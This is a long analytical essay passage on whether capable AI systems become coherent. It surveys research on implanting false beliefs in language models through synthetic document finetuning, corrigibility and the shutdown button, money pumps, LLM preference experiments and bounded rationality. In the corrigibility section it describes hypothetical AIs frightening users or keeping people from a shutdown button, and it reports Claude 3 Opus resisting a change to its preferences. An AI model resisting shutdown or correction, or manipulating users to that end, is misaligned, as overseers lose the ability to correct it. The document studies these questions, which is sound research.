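Researchers have deliberately given language models false beliefs, partly to see how a model behaves when it wrongly thinks that nobody is testing it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of doing this, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The first was to assert the falsehood in a persuasive prompt. The second was to edit the network directly to replace one association with another. The third, synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that supported the falsehood.

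For each falsehood, the researchers first described a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the description could specify whether a year on Earth would still be the same length. So they supplied many of the supporting false beliefs that the horrified reader had predicted. This support made a difference. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the falsehood elsewhere.

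Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model held a belief in three ways. They first checked whether the model used the belief in other tasks. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, by asking it to find errors in a text that agreed with the falsehood, and by having another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

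Models given the falsehood only in a prompt used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct editing mostly failed. Models trained on documents often defended their false beliefs and tried to convert the other model, citing details from the invented world. How well these beliefs lasted depended on how plausible they were to begin with. The table describes the third method. The probes it mentions are a stricter kind that the researchers trained, using a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

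| Kind of falsehood | Example | How such beliefs fared |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held under challenge, and probes could not detect them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held under challenge, and probes missed three out of five |
| Technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held under challenge, but probes detected them |
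| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often broke under challenge, and probes detected them |

A probe flagging a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The invented documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that.

The gravity case is the closest of these to the false sum, because so much else depends on the law of gravity. Under an inverse-cube law, a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit would spiral into its star or away from it. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the belief affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Like Lewis on the street and on the train, it relied on different information in different situations.

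More thinking did little to weaken the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, think for up to about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still answered 450°F. It changed position while reasoning in at most about a tenth of cases. Larger models also held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, perhaps because they learn more from the same documents.

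This is evidence against the view that a more capable system automatically discards its errors. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for re-examining their firm beliefs. The models also couldn't learn from the world during these tests, because their parameters were fixed. A superintelligence that kept learning would encounter evidence against the false sum whenever it counted two groups of 222 things.

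### Belief or pretence?

A model might give false answers because it is pretending to believe them. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes training a model on a false claim about honey spoiling, and also simply telling a model to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four measures of belief from earlier research, and did almost as well with extra prompts intended to expose pretence. But in a similar test by Slocum and colleagues, the pretending model did well on direct questions and poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept their beliefs.

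One way to tell whether a model believes something false or is only playing along is to make the belief dangerous to act on. In a comment on the honey experiment, someone proposed teaching a model that uranium is lighter than air, then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Because companies train models to avoid harm, a model that was only playing along might answer no. But some models stay in a role even when it leads to harmful answers, so this test isn't decisive either.

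A model may also recall the false fact when asked about it directly but not use it when carrying out a task. Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that this happened often and was one of their biggest problems. Writing documents about the task itself helped. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites software, but documents about rewriting that kind of software could.

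Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever its prompt listed as a fact. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of falsehoods, with each document preceded by the falsehood it was about, and then tested it on new falsehoods. One of the falsehoods was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. On simple questions about new falsehoods, the original model treated them as its own knowledge 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 falsehoods, it did so 86% of the time.

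Sutradhar and Roger also decoded the model's internal activity into words while it answered. In the original model, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often for falsehoods than for true statements. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for falsehoods, which suggests that it wasn't just hiding its disbelief. But when a user insisted that it was wrong, the trained model backed down more easily than models trained on a single falsehood, and obvious falsehoods were again the hardest to implant. Sutradhar and Roger think that more capable models may resist the method because they are better at detecting when a supposed fact conflicts with what they have learned.

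The experiments suggest that a capable system can keep a false belief if little else it knows bears on the matter. In Slocum and colleagues' data, the probability that a model gave to a falsehood before training predicted fairly well how firmly the model would believe it afterwards. A golfer's career decision has few consequences for other subjects, so a model can be wrong about it and right about nearly everything else. The sum 222 + 222 may appear in very few documents, but the method that gives every other sum also gives this one, so a system that is good at arithmetic has about as much reason to reject 555 as it could have to reject anything. Training could probably still make the system say 555, but would be much less likely to make it use 555 when counting.

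### Do goals behave like sums?

Yudkowsky's example is about a false belief, but he is worried about goals, and *AGI Ruin* describes an important difference between the two. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and in Yudkowsky's phrase "reality hits back". For example, a robot that gets a sum wrong runs out of tiles. But a robot that wants something its makers didn't intend need not encounter any evidence against wanting it. Many different sets of goals are stable and free of contradiction, even though there is roughly one correct description of the world.

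This seems to undermine the comparison. If the world doesn't correct goals, a trained willingness to be switched off could last as well as any other goal. Yudkowsky replies that the pressure against it comes from the system's own planning. A mind has no prior opinion on many questions of value, but being switched off interferes with nearly everything it might want, so a willingness to accept it conflicts with the rest of its reasoning, much as 222 + 222 = 555 conflicts with the rest of arithmetic.

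The reply works if the willingness is an exception to what the system wants, but is weaker if it is part of what the system wants. Reasoning well doesn't push someone who wants to win at chess by the rules to move an opponent's king when nobody is looking. Similarly, a system that really wanted to pursue its other goals only while people could correct it would make no mistake by letting them switch it off.

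MIRI's researchers have found it hard to specify such a goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reproduces their companion material for a 2025 book, describes an AI that follows instructions until someone presses a button and then wants only to shut down. If the AI expects shutting down to be easier than following instructions, it has a reason to get the button pressed, for instance by frightening its users. If it expects the opposite, it has a reason to keep people away from the button.

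Another proposal turned out to be equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. This false belief is central to the AI's planning, and it leads to other odd beliefs. The AI would have a reason to terrify its users after every setback, so that they would always press the button. Since it believes they can't press it, it would conclude that setbacks can't happen.

These failures show that several obvious designs don't work, but not that every design must fail. Experiments on today's models suggest that training can shape goals in different ways. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical further training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the specification. Unlike arithmetic lessons, which would lead the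 models towards a single answer, the identical training did not lead them towards a single set of goals.

Trained traits sometimes hold outside the training cases. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that traits trained into Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried over to situations unlike those in training. But MIRI points to a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted an attempt to change its preferences, as MIRI's argument predicts. A critic commenting on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* objects that people who expect AI to resist correction count each such case as confirmation but don't change their minds when the cause turns out to be easy to fix. Neither result settles what would happen in a superintelligence. A good test would need a system that had a strong reason to drop the trait and was capable enough to recognize that reason.

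## An agent whose preferences run in a circle

No fact about the world can show that a preference is false, but preferences can be inconsistent with each other. The best-known argument that intelligence leads to consistency is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose out because of them.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an option for one it prefers. The agent starts with A.

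| Swap | The agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | $1 |
| C for B | B | $2 |
| B for A | A | $3 |

The agent now has what it started with but is $3 poorer, and it would agree to the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers being in Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. That person will waste a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

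These preferences break transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. We can't give the three options scores that match the preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Any of the six possible rankings of the three options would stop the pump, so the argument doesn't determine which preference the agent should change.

### From circles to expected utility

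Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the argument to quantities. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three, so no single exchange rate fits all her trades.

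The same reasoning applies to choices that matter more. Robert runs a hospital on a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more lives for less money. If no such improvement is possible, we can describe him as putting roughly one price on every life, even if he would be horrified by the idea. (The description is only rough because some options are too big for what is left of his budget.)

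The value of a gamble depends on probabilities. Suppose an orange is worth two apples to you and a plum half an apple. Someone offers, in return for one apple, to toss a coin and give you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so you should accept. Economists call these values utilities. An agent that follows standard decision theory maximises expected utility, which means it always chooses the option with the highest expected value in these units.

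Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that any system can represent its preferences by a utility function in this way unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. He concluded that advanced AI systems will try to act like the rational agents of economics, and that almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification. Yudkowsky qualifies the first conclusion. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that we might not be able to spot the lapses of a machine much more capable than we are, so it would look coherent to us.

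The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the premises of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). First, for any agent that breaks the rules of expected utility theory, there are trades that would bring it a certain loss. Second, advanced AI will not be vulnerable to such losses. A third premise, needed for the conclusion to be useful, is that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

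### What the theorems prove

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
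- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posted *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) under the name EJT, points out that this theorem only describes agents who satisfy the axioms. It doesn't show that an agent who breaks one must lose money or end up worse off in any other way. He finds the same gap in the other theorems that AI researchers had cited. Some derive expected utility from different axioms. Others, including those about Dutch books, concern only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does show that agents who don't maximise expected utility choose worse policies than they could have, but it assumes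 that their preferences are complete and transitive.

Some readers objected to the title because they use "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles has a certain property, and there are many such proofs. Thornley replied that the first premise of the argument is still unproved, whatever we call the theorems. He is right, and the dispute over the name matters little. The premise depends on finding a money pump for each axiom, and money-pump arguments need assumptions that a theorem does not.

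### Preferences with gaps

The circle breaks transitivity, but Thornley concentrates on completeness, which looks harmless. He shows that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and he calls this a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot as soon as you add a dollar to it, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when you add a dollar to the egg.

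An agent with gaps in its preferences can end up worse off. Suppose it holds the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, which it doesn't consider worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it doesn't consider worse than the album, so it has lost a dollar. But its preferences didn't require either swap, and Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album after the first swap, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

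This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose it turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it choose C over a preferred B only if B were forbidden for being worse than A. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down.

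A more cautious agent would trade only for something it strictly prefers, but Thornley notes that it could then miss out on gains. An agent holding the egg, with the chance to swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg and a dollar, would refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. His own policy permits both swaps.

The strongest reply comes from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Gustafsson argues that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Someone who has never owned a dollar can rationally take the egg instead of the album, so someone who gave up the egg and a dollar a minute ago can too. But the two swaps together are irrational, so at least one of them must be irrational. Since the second is rational, it must be the first. He derives a general duty to avoid such first steps, then builds a pump in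 which an agent with gaps in its preferences has no acceptable way out.

Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. To predict that capable agents will have complete preferences, we would have to assume that they ignore the options they have turned down. But they have an obvious reason to remember those options, since doing so protects them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley and reports that many decision theorists do not think rationality requires complete preferences.

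Bales suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. There is something to this, since an agent that gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, and then refuses the egg, has acted exactly as if it had ranked the album highest all along. A gap in its preferences would show only if the agent started afresh on another day and chose the other way.

The defence of gaps in preferences does not work for circular preferences. Suppose the agent in the table has swapped A for C and tries to follow Thornley's policy. Under the policy it can't take B, because it prefers A to B and has already turned A down. But it also prefers B to C, so this time the policy does make it act against a preference. The agent could avoid this particular pump if it foresaw that taking B would lead it back to A, because it prefers C to A. Gustafsson's pumps are designed to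 work even on agents who know every offer in advance, although his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

Nobody has a true money pump for continuity. Bales describes an agent that won't accept even a tiny risk of C for a better prize. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same amount to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This is strange, but the agent gets something for each penny, so the loss isn't certain. Some designers want an AI that violates continuity on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over a robot's other tasks, so that no amount of useful work could make up for disobeying it.

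### Will a capable agent avoid such losses?

Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and an agent that anyone can exploit with three offers is not competent. This is a good reason to expect that advanced systems won't have simple circles in their preferences among things they trade often, but a weaker reason to expect that they will have no circles at all. One of Thornley's readers said that an extremely powerful AI could break the axioms over one tiny matter that never came up. Removing every inconsistency would also take time and computing power that the agent might use better elsewhere, as Cherniak argued about beliefs.

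The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always write one that ranks what the agent did above every alternative. The agent that paid $3 to get A back may enjoy swapping. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped them, but they wanted to visit Paris and then come home.

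If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then knowing that an AI maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by assuming at the start what the agent wants. Alice wants more fruit and Robert wants to save lives, and given those aims some choices are worse than others. Grace (2021) accepts Shah's point as a matter of logic but thinks that agents are still under pressure to become coherent. Agents already have some goals, rather than choosing from all possible utility functions. An agent that keeps undermining its goals can do better by removing the conflict, and will then pursue them more steadily.

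The money pump argument therefore works only against an agent that gains nothing by going round the cycle of trades. With that condition, it is a sound argument against circular preferences, but it falls well short of showing that every capable agent must maximise expected utility.

### Pairs of outcomes put to language models

Researchers can test whether a language model's preferences run in circles if they choose the options beforehand. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

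To score transitivity, the researchers sampled sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a circle. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circles, so a model that answered by coin toss would score 25%. The largest models scored below 1%.

They also checked whether a utility function could account for the choices as a whole. Their model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is then

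Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others.

The predictions were more accurate for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, gave firmer answers, and valued gambles closer to their expected utility. They were less willing to have their preferences changed, as Omohundro would have predicted, although this was measured only by how they ranked descriptions of such changes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of utility function to seven newer models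 and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. However, the models did no better work when it would bring about outcomes they had ranked highly.

### Neutral answers, order and wording

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't express indifference or a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from different countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

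This shows that the ranking depended on the format. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since a model may have learned that "No preference" is the polite answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when stating their preferences, and the share of such answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. "Depends" is hard to use when fitting a utility function, because it might mean indifference, a gap in the model's preferences, or a reasonable request for more information.

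Trivial changes to how a question is asked can affect a model's answer more than the question's content does. Khan and colleagues gave models a survey of global opinion and reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. They chose a particular option 4.3% of the time with one wording and 68.8% with the other.

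Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, cancels a habit of picking whichever option comes first, but it can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse, using seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm and disloyalty. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the option the model favoured in each pair fitted a single ranking, whereas only about one in 400 sets of random choices would. But swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the outcome in 26 of 30 comparisons, and once it almost reversed Grok's ranking.

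When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models had a ranking without circles, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of these four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets of choices that went into the average. Averaging may also partly explain the low rate of circles in *Utility Engineering*. However, Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and recorded the first word of each answer, so their models had no chance to think.

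### One wavering ranking or several steady ones

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models and found that, for nearly every model and topic, the circles were too large and too regular to come from one ranking with random slips, which is how researchers usually explain them. This was true even when the wording and the order were kept fixed. The questions were about jokes, city populations, radioactive isotopes, and whom a runaway car should hit. In one circle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

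They propose that a model has several rankings, each free of circles, and that a different one may guide it each time it answers. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

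The agent will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Its overall preferences form a circle, although none of the rankings does. This resembles Lewis's explanation of his beliefs about Princeton, in which each fragment was consistent but the whole was not.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, but the number of rankings varied with the topic. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the runaway car and about three for the jokes. People's answers about the car needed between two and three. Wasson and colleagues found less support for mixtures, which could account for only 13 of their 60 sets. But their test was stricter because it did not allow for random answers.

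### Adding a little more of what the model wants

Thornley's way of detecting a gap was to improve one option slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did something similar with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. If it chooses B instead, but agrees that the improved A is better than A, its preferences run in a circle. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

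Yet on average only 59.5% of the comparisons passed the full test, in which a better version must never do worse than a poorer one against the same rival. The test is strict: a model fails if it chooses one version 50% of the time and a better one 48%, although such a small drop is hardly evidence of circular preferences. On a more lenient measure, nearly all the models' choices rose with the quality of the outcome. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80%, but its choices changed very little from the worst version to the best.

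Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence grows with size. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one did best. Time to reason made more difference:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These results don't refute the trend in *Utility Engineering*, which covered a much wider range of ability and counted only outright circles. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), too, the smaller models favoured the option in one position so strongly that the researchers could not fit a statistical model to their choices, while larger models had a milder form of the same bias. Very weak models have hardly any stable preferences and stronger ones have many, but among already capable models, greater size doesn't reliably remove the remaining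 inconsistencies. A model answering a survey also loses nothing by having circular preferences, so it lacks the incentive that the money pump was supposed to provide.

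## A bet on a distant digit of pi

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the American statistician Leonard Savage discussed problems in standard decision theory, which he had done much to establish. One was how to bet on a remote digit of pi. In a passage that the philosopher Ian Hacking quotes, Savage says that to comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, although this would "really be wasteful" if it cost more than the prize.

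The theory requires this because a consequence can never be less probable than the statement that implies it. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi determine every digit, so if the digit in question is 7, anyone certain of the axioms must be certain that it is 7.

Even a little doubt about the digit leads to absurd probabilities. Suppose Clara is certain of the axioms but gives a 10% chance to the digit being 3. The axioms and "the digit is 3" contradict each other, so together they imply every statement. By the theory's rule about consequences, Clara would then have to give every statement at least a 10% chance, including "Paris is in Peru".

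Clara needs to know the digit to follow the theory. But under the theory, she counts as already certain of it, like Watson with Moriarty's note within reach, so finding it out isn't worth even a cent to her.

### What the digit is worth

Suppose Clara gets one free guess and wins $10 if she is right. She knows nothing that favours one digit over another, so she gives each a 10% chance, and a guess is worth $1. If she computed the digit first, she would be sure of the $10. Computing is therefore worth $9 to her, and she gains from it only if it costs less than that. If the computer time cost $50, she would win the bet but lose $40 overall.

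Partial knowledge is also worth money. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers someone who knows only that the 10^100th digit is odd, for whom 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 seem equally likely. A guess would then be worth $2. So Clara should pay up to $1 for a test that told her only whether the digit was odd or even, and then up to $8 more for the digit itself.

Pi's digits aren't random, so it may be unclear what a 10% chance means here. MacFie defines it by the bets a person considers fair. If Clara gives 3 a 10% chance, she thinks a ticket paying $1 if the digit is 3 is worth 10 cents. Gödel thought people could also estimate probabilities for more general claims about pi, such as the claim that for every n, at least one digit between the nth and the n²th is not 0. The philosopher George Boolos wondered how far someone would have to check before this became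 more than 99.9% probable. If we treat the digits like rolls of a ten-sided die, checking n = 2 is enough. That case involves a single digit, which isn't 0. The next case involves five digits, which have a 1 in 100,000 chance of all being 0, and later cases are far less likely to fail.

The problem with Clara's calculation is that a program that only prints "7" would win this bet every time with very little computation. MacFie therefore argues that assessing a method on one question makes no sense, because the best method is always to state the right answer. We have to consider a set of questions instead. Over a long stretch of pi's digits, the program that prints "7" would presumably be right about one time in ten, and Clara's $1 is a fair value for it.

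### A bookmaker who knows the digit

The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that guarantees a loss. The argument resembles the money pump but applies to degrees of belief. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. They have then paid $1.20 for a certain return of $1.

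Clara's ten probabilities add up to 100%, so this trick doesn't work on her. But a bookmaker who knows that the digit is 7 can buy a ticket from her for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and she will lose 90 cents. Pi has the same digits in every possible world, so by the usual definition she has accepted a guaranteed loss. She can protect herself from every such bookmaker only by being certain of the right digit, which is why the standard argument requires logical omniscience.

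But a bookmaker who has peeked at a tossed coin can also guarantee a profit from someone who gives heads a 50% chance, and nobody concludes that 50% was irrational. A defender of the standard argument will say that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. That is true, but it doesn't help Clara, who can't tell which digit is the necessary one and who loses, like the person betting on the coin, because the bookmaker knows more.

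A newer argument appeals to accuracy. We can score Clara's probabilities by squaring the gap between each one and the truth (1 for the right digit, 0 for the others) and adding up the squares. Her score is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, where lower is better. Someone certain of 7 would score 0, which is better than Clara's score in every possible world. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, replies that a rational belief is not the same as an accurate one. Clara's case supports this. If she became certain of a digit picked at random, she would score 2 nine times out of ten, for an average of 1.8. As far as she can tell, that would be twice as bad as staying unsure.

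### Hacking's possibilities and Good's costs

Hacking answered Savage in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He proposed that something is possible for a person unless she knows it is false. All ten digits are then possible for Clara until she works out which is right. She has to give a logical truth a probability of 1 only if she knows it is a logical truth.

Her ten probabilities should still add up to 100%, because she knows that the digit has exactly one value. If she gave each digit a 20% chance, she would pay $2 for ten tickets that together returned $1, and a bookmaker who knew no more about pi than she did could take her money. Hacking thought this was the right sort of bookmaker to worry about.

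In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring object that Hacking's rules are extremely weak. Hacking didn't require people to make even the easiest inferences, because he thought any such general requirement would "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". Suppose Clara learns that the digit is odd but doesn't conclude that it isn't 4. Hacking's rules allow her to keep giving 4 a 10% chance. A bookmaker who was her equal would have missed the inference too, so he couldn't exploit her mistake. As the philosopher Ellery Eells complained, this makes people rational as long as they don't notice that their probabilities clash.

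Hacking explains how Clara can be unsure of the digit, but she also needs to decide whether to compute it. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed that people maximise expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking. In 1967 he also proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. As Wheeler notes, the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and its defenders say that any apparent exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

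The proof compares choosing after a discovery with choosing before it. Each of the ten possible digits has a 10% chance of being right. If Clara learns the digit first, she can make the best guess in every case and win $10. If she doesn't, she has to make the same guess in all ten cases and wins in only one, for an average of $1. At worst, a discovery leaves her choice unchanged. If learning the digit costs c dollars, she should compare 10 − c with 1, so the most she should pay is $9.

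Good's proposal depends on something like Hacking's. If Clara's probabilities were logically omniscient, she would already be sure of the $10, and computing the digit would have no value to her. To work out the value of ruling out a false mathematical statement, she must first be able to treat it as possible.

### Deciding how long to think

Clara may not know what the computation will cost. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to cost $4 or $20. The average cost is $12, so if she has to decide now, she should guess. If she could find out the cost first, she would compute the digit at $4 and guess at $20. Computing would leave her with $6, and guessing would get her $1 on average. This averages $3.50, which is $2.50 more than she would get by guessing now, so finding out the cost is worth up to $2.50.

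Finding out how much effort a method would take also requires effort, and Clara may not know how much. She could try to estimate that, but then she would have to decide whether the estimate was worth making, and so on without end. If she had to settle every such question before acting, she would never name a digit. MacFie avoids the regress by assuming that whoever compares the methods has unlimited time. This is a reasonable simplification for a mathematical model, but it doesn't help a person who has limited time to place a bet.

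The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022), reviews two other ways to stop the regress of deciding how to decide. The economist Barton Lipman proved that if we keep adding levels, usually uncountably many, the decision problems converge to a single problem that includes every option for acting or thinking. The best option in that problem then determines what to do at every level below. But no real person faces a problem of that size. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that at some level we should stop deliberating and take an option that is good enough. Thorstad replies that we still have to choose what counts as good enough and the order in which to consider the options, and we can deliberate about both.

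His own solution is to treat the levels as separate problems. Clara has to decide which digit to name, whether to compute it, and perhaps whether to estimate how much effort computing it would take. Each problem has a best option, and she can choose well in one even if she has chosen badly in another. A level poses a problem for her only if she has a real choice to make there, which probably rules out all but the first few. Even if she could deliberate at the twelfth level, the rational choice there might be to do nothing.

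This seems right. A mind can stop thinking without first deciding how long to think, just as Achilles could infer Z without another premise. Clara may stop at the wrong point. If she could have learned the cost of the computation for 50 cents and didn't, she made a mistake that cost her $2 on average. But that is an ordinary mistake about one decision, and she can still make a sensible guess.

She also doesn't have to calculate any of these expected values. At any moment on a walk you could add 181 and 457 in your head or start humming the national anthem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the rule of maximising expected utility only specifies which of these options to choose and doesn't require you to evaluate them all. You might choose the right one by habit. This answers the complaint that following the rule would mean calculating all day, but it doesn't answer Savage,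 because with omniscient probabilities the rule requires Clara to say "7", and she has no habit that would reliably lead her to the right digit.

### Judging the guess and the thinking behind it

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad thinks this sounds paradoxical only because it does not distinguish the act from the deliberation that led to it.

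One of his examples is someone who books the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called this method satisficing. It saves a lot of time, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then take a barely adequate one for $149. Simon held that behaviour is rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, so by his standard even that booking is rational if her method was sensible.

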